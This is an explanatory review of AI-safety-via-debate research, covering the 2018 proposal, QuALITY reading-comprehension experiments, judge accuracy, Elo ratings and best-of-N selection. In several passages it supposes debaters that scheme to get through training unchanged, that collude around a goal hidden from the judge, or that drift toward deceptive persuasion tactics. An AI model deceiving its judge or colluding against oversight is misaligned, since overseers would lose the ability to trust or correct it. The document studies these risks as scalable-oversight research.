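# Language-model debate experiments and what they reveal about debater incentives

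## How debate is meant to work and how it is tested

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue against each other, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and since 2023 several groups have tried it with large language models. Most of these experiments measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. They give much less evidence about what the debaters are trying to achieve, which matters because the method relies on them actually opposing each other.

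Debate is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use as part of shaping language models. In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives examples where a person under time pressure may struggle. Confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, and evaluating a literature review takes hours. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight.

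### The 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei began by observing that a supervisor who misses a flaw could ask a second AI system to point it out. The supervisor must then decide whether the alleged flaw is real, and may need help with that too. In a debate, the AI systems can keep raising objections until they reach one that the supervisor can settle.

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The judge might be instructed, for example, to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate.

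The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate stopped at Bob's first answer, the judge might choose Bali without thinking of passports. If it stopped at Alice's objection, the judge might choose Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing to add that it expects would change the judge's mind. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer.

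A complete case for one destination would include every argument, every reply to it and every reply to those replies, which is far too much for a person to read. A debate follows just one sequence of arguments and replies. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on an astronomical number of continuations, but one game between two strong players is decent evidence about the best move, and a novice can count the score at the end.

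Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, offers a precise analogy for debate. Let H be a judge that can only run quick checks. Given a question q and one statement x from a single system, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) accepts?" If an opponent replies with y, the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

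For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice gives a total. If it is wrong, her count for the lower or upper half of the range must also be wrong, and Bob says which half. She splits that half, he picks the wrong part again, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge only has to do a little addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, because people are not algorithms and trained models do not play perfectly.

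The proposal in *AI safety via debate* depends on its central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, the hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own). To approach such an equilibrium, the paper proposes self-play, in which a system trains by debating a copy of itself, as the Go program AlphaZero trained by playing itself. OpenAI's companion post of the same title (2018) acknowledges that there is no guarantee self-play will reach such an equilibrium, and that people may turn out to be poor judges.

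### Building a judge who is outmatched

Debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor does not know, but on such questions nobody can check whether the judge is right. Experimenters therefore simulate this situation using questions with known answers. They hide the answers from the judge and put the judge at a disadvantage to the debaters. They then measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge ends up answering correctly.

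The first such experiment came with the 2018 proposal. Two debaters saw the whole image of a handwritten digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, with one of them arguing for a false digit. The judge, an image classifier, had to name the digit after seeing six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. OpenAI explained that the debaters' extra knowledge stood in for capabilities the judge lacks.

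Most of the language-model work makes the same substitution. The gap between debaters and judge can be one of information, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, or one of capability, where everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task. An information gap is easy to create and describe, but the judge may reason as well as the debaters do, and the debaters may help partly by fetching evidence. A capability gap is closer to the case people worry about but harder to measure. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured it by having each model attempt the tasks alone. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, the debater, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 60.5%, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models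 Do Not*, relied instead on general benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, justify using an AI model as the judge by saying they expect developers to use a previous-generation model to oversee the training of the next one.

Many experiments also change the 2018 rules by assigning each debater an answer to defend, whether or not it is true. With one debater on each of two answers, exactly one is right and the judge starts from even odds. Assigning sides does not guarantee that the debaters will disagree. Models tuned to be truthful might still drift into saying the same thing in different words, so Carro and colleagues added a rule that each debater must keep to a coherent overall stance.

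In other studies, a proposer writes its own solution and a critic responds to it, without assigned sides. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic may agree, so both can win. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the rewards are opposed. The judge votes eight times on whether the proposer wins. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 minus that share. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

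Judge accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The lower baseline is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the candidate answers. Where there is an information gap, the upper baseline is the same judge's accuracy with full access to the text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced an intermediate baseline called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the same judge, who can usually question it. That answer is wrong half the time. The consultant gets twice a debater's length allowance, so that the judge reads about as much in either format. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, with one adviser who knows more than the rater and cannot be trusted.

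Elasky and colleagues think that consultancy can be an artificially weak opponent for debate, since it forces the consultant to argue for answers it would never have given. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede much the same about their own results, and add open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. They would count a clear win over the unaided judge as much stronger evidence for debate than a win over consultancy. That seems right, and it makes studies that report only the comparison with consultancy less convincing.

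### QuALITY, and one question from start to finish

Debate experiments with an information gap usually take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension set of 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions on English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers read each text in full. To find out which questions required careful reading, Pang and colleagues gave one group of annotators 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer, and gave another group no time limit. The 3,360 questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong form the harder half. Readers with no time limit scored 93.5% on a sample of the whole set and 89.1% on its hard part.

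Debate studies mostly draw on the short science fiction stories in that harder half. They cut the four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that annotators rated most tempting. Because the stories are fiction, a judge cannot work out the answer from general knowledge. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

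In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) set rules that later studies borrowed from. Each debate has three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They may quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. The experimenters instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations. Each debater also has a space for reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. Language-model judges tend to favour whichever debater appears in a particular position on the page, so the judge reads every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped the second time.

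In an invented story, a ship's engineer named Tamsin reports a working water recycler as broken, and a judge who has not read the story must choose between two explanations. Answer A is that she wants the ship to dock where her brother once worked. Answer B is that she has been selling water to the passengers and needs to hide it. A is correct, but both sound plausible.

Debater A opens by quoting a line in which Tamsin recalls the name of the only nearby dock that stocks the spare part, and explains that her brother worked there. Debater B quotes a log entry showing that the tanks are forty litres short, and a remark about Tamsin's new boots. All these quotations are genuine. B is probably ahead, because the missing water and new boots suggest that Tamsin sold the water. In the second round, A quotes a later passage in which the captain catches the cook filling bottles. B objects that nothing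 quoted so far mentions a brother. The objection is fair, and A uses its last turn to quote a line in which Tamsin asks the dockmaster about him. B uses its last turn to claim that Tamsin and the cook shared the profits, but the program cannot find B's supporting quotation in the story. The judge picks A with 80% confidence.

The verdict counts as correct. If the reward were the judge's confidence, A would receive 0.8 and B 0.2. If B had been a consultant, with no opponent, the judge would have had the missing litres and the boots as evidence, and no particular reason to ask about the cook. The program that checked quotations also mattered because, as Khan and colleagues note, without verified quotations the debater on the wrong side could make up a different story.

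### Told to win, selected for winning, trained on wins

Debater B defended the water-selling theory because the experimenter assigned it. The transcript contains no evidence of what B wanted, or of whether "wanted" is the right word. Researchers have three ways of getting a model to argue hard for its side, and it is easy to infer too much from each.

The easiest way to give a debater an incentive to win is to instruct it to. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues told each debater that its goal was to persuade the judge, and reminded consultants that winning was the main aim, "not absolute honesty". Such instructions compete with the effects of the model's earlier training. Khan and colleagues had to revise their prompts many times to stop models conceding when arguing for the wrong answer, and Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to improve an argument.

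Best-of-N sampling goes a step further by selecting among arguments. A model writes N arguments, and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most convincing. Khan and colleagues used up to 32 arguments. The arguments that reach the judge become more persuasive, and the judges in that study also became more accurate. Selection does not change the debater's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour.

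Training debaters on wins does change them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had a small open model, Llama 3 8B, debate copies of itself, and rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge would be in that debater's answer at the end of the debate. Training then made the better-rewarded speeches more likely. Reward and instructions can have opposing effects. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prompted their models to misbehave, training for reward still raised accuracy.

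A reward describes what training reinforces, but the trained model may pursue something else. A debater that wins reliably might value winning or the judge's approval. It might value accuracy, if accurate arguments won during training. It might also value something outside the debate and win in order to get through training unchanged, which researchers call scheming. All of these motives could produce the same speeches and the same win rate on ordinary questions.

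The early experiments were not designed to distinguish between these. Kenton and colleagues said in 2024 that prompting models to play the roles gives little evidence about the incentives that training would create. Khan and colleagues left open whether debate suits deceptive models, since theirs had all been through RLHF and tended towards honesty. The same uncertainty applies to a pair of debaters, because two with a shared goal unknown to the judge could still argue fiercely over Tamsin's recycler and every other question that did not affect that goal.

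## How winning, honesty and judge accuracy are related

Judge accuracy in a debate experiment determines how much a reward for winning would favor defending the true answer over a false one. Suppose two copies of one model debate a question, one defending the true answer and the other a false one, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. The judge is right exactly when the true side wins, so judge accuracy, a, is also the true side's win rate. The true side's average reward is therefore a and the false side's is 1 − a, so the true side gets a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 more on average.

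| Judge accuracy | True side's average reward | False side's average reward | Advantage of the true side (2a − 1) | Equivalent gap in Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 70 |
| 76% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 200 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 346 |

The last two accuracies come from Khan and colleagues, whose language-model judges scored 76% and human judges 88% after reading debates. Without a debate, their human judges scored 60%. The other columns are calculated from the accuracies, not reported in the paper.

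When a judge is 50% accurate, a debater is equally likely to win on either side. At 88% accuracy, the true side wins about seven debates for each one it loses. The central claim of the 2018 proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, implies that the true side should win well over half of debates between capable debaters.

Part of the true side's advantage may not come from debating. Human judges who ignored the debaters and went with their first guess would give the true side an advantage of 0.20, so debate added about 0.56 of the 0.76 advantage. The language-model judge was 48% accurate unaided, and debate also added 0.56 to the true side's advantage with that judge.

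The calculation changes if the reward is the judge's confidence instead of its verdict, as it was when Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters. The a in the formula then has to be the average confidence that the judge places in the true answer, which can be well below its accuracy. Take a judge who is right 76% of the time and always reports 76% confidence in its choice. The true side gets 0.76 in the debates it wins and 0.24 in those it loses, or 0.635 on average, so its advantage shrinks from 0.52 to 0.27. An overconfident judge with the same accuracy would give the true side a larger advantage. Khan and colleagues found that their language-model judges were overconfident and their human judges underconfident, so the human judges' higher accuracy might help the true side less under this kind of reward than under one based on the verdict.

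### Persuasiveness and Elo ratings

The advantage compares the two sides of a question, while persuasiveness compares debaters. Debates between copies of the same model can't measure persuasiveness, because a model that debates itself wins half its debates however good or bad it is. Khan and colleagues therefore measured judge accuracy in debates between copies, and persuasiveness in a separate tournament between different debaters.

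In the tournament, each pair of opponents argued each question twice, swapping sides. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater that was assigned more of the easy ones would look stronger than it was. If X beats Y in 85% of debates when X has the true answer and in 45% when it has the false one, X's overall win rate is 65%.

Averaging a debater's win rate over both sides also exposes a failure that judge accuracy hides. If a debater always conceded when it had the false answer, the judge would always be right and the true side's advantage would reach its maximum of 1. But such debates would be useless on questions the model gets wrong, because neither side would argue properly for the correct answer. The conceding debater's average win rate could not exceed 50%, since it would lose every debate on the false side. Khan and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gave the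 false side its own tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They recommend improving debaters by win rate rather than judge accuracy, and win rate can also be measured without an answer key.

A win rate depends on the opponent, so researchers convert win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should beat the second with probability

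1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% win rate. A win rate of w corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)) points. For a 76% win rate, w / (1 − w) is 3.17, its logarithm is 0.50, and the gap is about 200 points. For 88%, the gap is about 346 points.

Khan and colleagues built the tournament's 20 debaters from four language models, varying how much each debater's arguments were selected and revised. Each debater met four opponents close to it in the standings. The researchers then fitted Elo ratings so that the predicted win rates were as close as possible to the observed ones. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set plain Claude 2.1 to zero. They also fitted a second set of ratings that treated each debater as two players, one that always had the true answer and one that always had the false answer. The gap between those two ratings is the true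 side's advantage in Elo points. It may not exactly match the gap in the table, because the ratings and the accuracies came from different debates on different questions.

Elo ratings from different papers are not directly comparable. The formula printed in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 paper uses 500 in place of the usual 400, so an accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of 250 points rather than 200.

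Debaters' persuasiveness ratings do not carry over well between judges. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, language-model judges rated one debater at 79 and another at −60, a gap that predicts a 69% win rate for the stronger. With human judges, the two debaters had very similar results. GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, also gave higher ratings to debaters who wrote more, which is one reason the debates had strict word limits. Persuasiveness in these studies is the ability to sway a particular judge, which depends only partly on good reasoning.

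### What the slope means

Researchers can plot each debater's rating against judge accuracy. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) describe the finding that accuracy improves with persuasiveness as the central empirical result of this line of work.

A more skilful debater can be better at defending both answers, so some of the improvement cancels out when it debates a copy of itself. Judge accuracy rises only if the side defending the correct answer improves more than the side defending the wrong one.

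If a debater is rated 50 when it has the true answer and −50 when it has the false one, the 100-point gap means that the judge is right 64% of the time. The debater's average rating could then rise by 100 points in different ways. If both ratings rise equally, to 150 and 50, accuracy stays at 64%. If they become 200 and 0, accuracy rises to 76%. If they become 110 and 90, it falls to 53%. The debater is equally persuasive in all three cases. The slope of accuracy against persuasiveness therefore shows whether extra skill raises or lowers the advantage of having the true answer. Each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02 to the reward advantage.

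Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing the true side grew with debater skill on stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues found that all their debaters had higher ratings when arguing the true side, but on text-only tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters, this gap did not clearly widen with skill. Truth can therefore have an advantage that does not grow as debaters improve. Debate would need a growing advantage if the debaters are to keep improving while the judge stays the same.

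In Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiments, judge accuracy fell as consultants' win rates rose, the opposite of the trend in debate. This is partly arithmetic, since a consultant who always convinces the judge, whichever answer it is assigned, leaves the judge right exactly half the time. Accuracy must therefore approach 50% as the win rate approaches 100%. Debate has no such limit, because one copy's win is the other's loss. But accuracy began to fall well before consultants' win rates neared 100%, because consultants with the false answer gained more from selection than those with the true one. Khan and colleagues explain this by saying that models tuned towards honesty start out poor at defending false answers and so have more room to improve. Debaters had the same room to improve, yet those with the true answer gained more, so having an opponent probably made the difference.

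In the tournament, the best predictor of a debater's rating was its underlying language model. GPT-4-Turbo used more genuine quotations than GPT-3.5-Turbo and invented fewer. The slope of judge accuracy against persuasiveness across different models therefore reflects differences in reading ability and honesty tuning as well as persuasive skill. Training would change a single model, and judge accuracy might follow a different slope as that model became more persuasive. Debaters that share a model and differ only in best-of-N are better evidence about the effect of training, and judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness among them too.

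Reedi and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied its instructions. They began with 35 prompts in seven families of debating strategy, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the lower-rated half of most families and had a language model write variants of the survivors. In one run, with a small model and ten questions, the correlation between rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.892. But ten questions are very few, and the plot included a family of deliberately inept strategies, which alone could strengthen the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the generations, but the deception family overtook it in the last two. Selecting for persuasion may well favour dishonest tactics even if accuracy improves on average.

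### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

In the version of best-of-N that Khan and colleagues used, a debater's turn goes as follows:

1. The debater writes N arguments, with the sampling made more random so that they differ.
2. A program strips out the private reasoning, rejects arguments that are too short or too long, and checks the quotations.
3. The opponent's real argument isn't available yet, so the program inserts a dummy reply, which merely asserts that the opponent's answer is the best one.
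4. A scoring model, which cannot see the story either, reads each argument beside the dummy and picks a winner. The argument's score is the log probability that the scoring model assigns to the debater's answer.
5. The argument with the highest score goes into the debate, and the program discards the rest.

Two candidate arguments printed in the paper have scores of −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95%, so both easily beat the dummy. The method picks the argument that looks most convincing unopposed, which may not be the one that holds up best against a real reply.

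Kenton and colleagues dropped the dummy and had the debater model compare its candidates directly. Choosing the best of four seemed to raise the debater's rating, but judge accuracy did not change substantially. They called this a mildly negative sign for training by debate, since best-of-N is meant to imitate training.

People disagree about whether best-of-N imitates training. When the paper by Khan and colleagues came out, one reader was surprised that its "more persuasive" debaters had not been trained against the judge, and thought the result would therefore generalise much less. The team replied that best-of-N closely approximates reinforcement learning. A more cautious version of the reply was only that it resembles a moderate amount of reinforcement learning if the judge's own model does the scoring, and that real training would apply much more pressure and spread the ratings more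 widely.

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favour arguments that the judge finds convincing, but best-of-N can only choose among arguments that the model already writes. If a misleading tactic appears in one argument out of 10,000, the chance of finding it among 16 samples is about 0.16%, and selecting it doesn't make it more likely on the next question. In reinforcement learning, each success makes the tactic a little more likely, and repeated successes can make it common. So even if judge accuracy rises with debaters' win rates under best-of-N, it could still fall if stronger optimisation uncovers such tactics.

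Khan and colleagues could also explore only a fairly narrow range of pressure. GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive beyond 16 samples, perhaps because they had made the sampling too random at 32. The choice of scorer also mattered. When the base version of GPT-4 scored the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with persuasiveness. But when GPT-4-Turbo scored the arguments, accuracy rose with persuasiveness for three different judge models, so the trend doesn't come purely from tailoring arguments to one judge.

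Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, later commented that the team had tested the slope only on QuALITY. He would not be surprised if people debating before a language-model judge found adversarial strategies that broke the relationship altogether. He wouldn't count this heavily against debate, because current language models are much more vulnerable than people to strange attacks. That is a reasonable defence of debate with human judges, but a weaker one if developers use AI judges for training, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect them to.

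### The true side and the honest debater

All these figures describe debaters who are assigned a side. A debater assigned the false answer cannot gain the true side's advantage by being honest. It earns nothing if it concedes, but if it argues as well as its copies do, it earns 1 − a on average, or 0.24 when the judge's accuracy, a, is 76%. In half of all assignments, a reward for winning therefore encourages the debater to make a false answer sound true.

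The advantage of defending the true answer would bear more directly on honesty if debaters chose their own side. With a judge of accuracy a, a debater that knew the truth would raise its chance of winning by 2a − 1 by defending it. A debater that identifies the true answer with probability k would gain (2k − 1)(2a − 1) by defending the answer it believes instead of the other, provided that its mistakes and the judge's are unrelated. With k at 84% and a at 76%, the gain is 0.35, compared with 0.52 for a debater that knew the truth. The assumption of unrelated mistakes is doubtful, since a question that is hard for the debater is often hard for the judge.

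Kenton and colleagues studied open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer, but no debater made that choice to earn a reward. They reused debates with assigned sides and counted as the chooser whichever debater had the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. On text-only tasks with no hidden article, this answer was correct 84% of the time. The result shows how well the model answers questions, but not which side a model would pick after training to win.

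A debater can also defend a true answer dishonestly. In the water recycler example, Debater A could have claimed that Tamsin had promised her brother a visit, which the story never mentions. If the judge had believed it, A would still have won, and the verdict would have counted as correct. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were more accurate when debaters presented only quotations than when they added their own arguments. The checked quotations favoured the truth in that setting, but letting debaters interpret them helped the false side.

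Losing is also a poor guide to dishonesty. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. A reward for winning would have given those debaters nothing for identifying the flaw.

The true side's advantage varies from question to question. When Khan and colleagues excluded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. Accuracy was 88% overall, so the judges must have been right on about 77% of the excluded questions. The true side's advantage was about 0.88 on the questions that remained and 0.54 on those excluded.

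Truth had the advantage in both groups, but an average can also hide topics on which truth loses. If accuracy is 80% on nine-tenths of the questions and 40% on the rest, the average is 76%, yet the false side earns 0.20 more than the true side on the remaining tenth. A single Elo rating would also hide this, because it assigns a debater the same persuasiveness on every question. If a debater has its own aim, the advantage that matters is the one on the few questions that affect that aim, and it could be far from the average.

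## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) were the first to try debate on QuALITY questions, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, and found that it did not help. They hired 14 people to write arguments for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they defended. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the whole story. Depending on the question, they saw the story alone, the story with the snippets, or the story with both snippets and arguments. They did best with the snippets and no arguments, and worst with the story alone.

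The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 judges up to five minutes for each decision. With only the story and the snippets, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant.

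Michael and colleagues later suggested why. Judges in both studies could read part of the story, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters. The debates were also short, so a debater could make a dubious claim without defending it for long, and the judges couldn't ask questions. Access to the story probably mattered most, because Khan and colleagues went on to get good results from debates that also had a fixed length and didn't let the judge ask questions.

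### People and GPT-4 as debaters

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Between February and August 2023, 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then spoke in turn. Each speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the software highlighted as genuine. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, and had to state a probability for each answer and choose whether to continue.

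The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who stopped immediately with 50% on each answer would score −1. After two continuations, a judge with 95% on the correct answer would score −0.17, and one with 95% on the wrong answer would score −4.42. This formula rewards judges for reporting what they believe, and the 0.05t penalty discourages them from prolonging the debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

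The team ran 413 sessions, some with people arguing and some with OpenAI's GPT-4. The judges were always people.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

When people argued, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect because the team introduced consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, by which time a somewhat different group was taking part. When they adjusted for who was judging, the p-value rose to 0.0487. They didn't measure judges' accuracy without any debate, but it was probably close to 50%, since most judges started near even odds.

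When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. They were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant for the right answer.

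Michael and colleagues saw a hopeful trend in these figures. Judges were more accurate in debate, and less accurate in consultancy, when the debaters and consultants were skilled people rather than GPT-4. Debate needs this pattern, but the evidence comes from only two kinds of debater, which differ in much more than skill. The team acknowledged that GPT-4's training in helpfulness and honesty may explain part of its weakness as a dishonest consultant.

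The team also examined the human sessions in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of those consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the debates, the debater with the true answer failed to use important evidence. In a third of them, the judge stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after switching sides. More skilful debaters should miss less evidence, and more skilful consultants should hide more of it. But more skilful debaters would also defend wrong answers better, so these errors alone don't show how greater skill would affect accuracy.

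### Training the debaters and the judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an attempt to train both the debaters and the judge, all of which were versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time. In the company's earlier attempts, the models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater made a single argument without seeing the other's.

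After reading both arguments, the judge gave each answer a numerical score. Each debater's reward was its own answer's score minus the other answer's score, so one debater's gain was exactly the other's loss. At first, each debater also received a reward from a preference model, a separate model that rates text. Both debaters could earn this reward at once, but further experiments without it gave similar results.

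The judge trained at the same time, learning from 1,586 questions to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. That is high for choosing between two answers about an unseen story. The wording of the answers may have hinted at the correct one, or the model's earlier training may have included some of the texts. By the end, seeing the arguments improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

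This result makes it less likely that the 2022 studies failed because they lacked back-and-forth. Each debater made one argument, as in the single-turn study, and the judge still benefited. The main difference was that this judge couldn't read the story.

Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N increased this further. But Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy, and thought the limits of current models were a more likely explanation than a flaw in debate. Accuracy did depend heavily on how evenly matched the debaters were. The judge handled mismatches better after training, but a debater with the true answer was still far from certain to beat a stronger opponent.

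### Stronger debaters and many more judgements

Khan and colleagues combined the hidden story and human judges with a wide range of model debaters. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each entered their tournament in seven versions, GPT-3.5-Turbo in five and Claude 1.3 in one. Some versions used best-of-N, and others used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic that has read the story suggests improvements to a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful suggestion, and the debater rewrites its argument. Best-of-N produced more persuasive debaters than critique-and-refinement. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 arguments ranked first in the combined ratings from all three model judges, and the team used it for their main experiment.

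The team hired 30 people as human judges and kept 21, selecting for agreement with one another and for good written explanations. They ignored accuracy because nobody would have an answer key for the questions debate is meant for. The final test had 47 questions and 953 judgements, about half of them on debates. The team generated a new transcript for each judgement.

| Judge | No debate | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
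|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Without a debate, the language-model judge scored 48%, which is chance level for a choice between two answers. People scored 60% without a debate, but on a separate batch of 24 questions, because a judge who had already read a debate about a story no longer counted as uninformed. Those questions may have been easier or harder to guess than the 47 in the main test, but a difference of 28 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone.

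A useful way to read the table is to ask how much of the available improvement debate achieved. Khan and colleagues calculate this as

(accuracy with debate − accuracy without) / (accuracy with the full story − accuracy without).

For the language model, this is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%. On a larger set of 400 questions, it was about 60%. The same calculation for people gives 97%, which is probably too high. It uses the 89% accuracy of the readers in Pang and colleagues' original study, but the debate questions were ones on which all the unhurried readers had agreed, so people with the full story would probably have scored above 89% on them.

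Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised the team, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards points they are unsure about. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy in both versions, although the evidence was stronger without questions (p = 0.001) than with them (p = 0.048). Language-model judges became less accurate when a model questioned the debaters between rounds.

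The paper also contains some partial replications. Before the final test, the team spent five weeks trying different prompts, word limits, models and amounts of selection on batches of fresh questions. Across these batches and the final test, human accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%, and debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both. Since the team was improving its methods throughout, these batches are weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

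Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found that human judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The debaters were human in the first study and language models in the second. The first study had also tested GPT-4 as a debater and found no such advantage. Khan and colleagues' models may have done better because they selected their arguments from 16 candidates and quoted more reliably. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also found that, on tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help.

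### Accuracy and persuasiveness

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Some judges also distinguished good debaters from bad ones better than others did. GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing from eight arguments, debated GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 32, and won 18% of the debates when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It won 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. A weak judge rewards good arguments less consistently, so debaters trained against it would get a weaker training signal.

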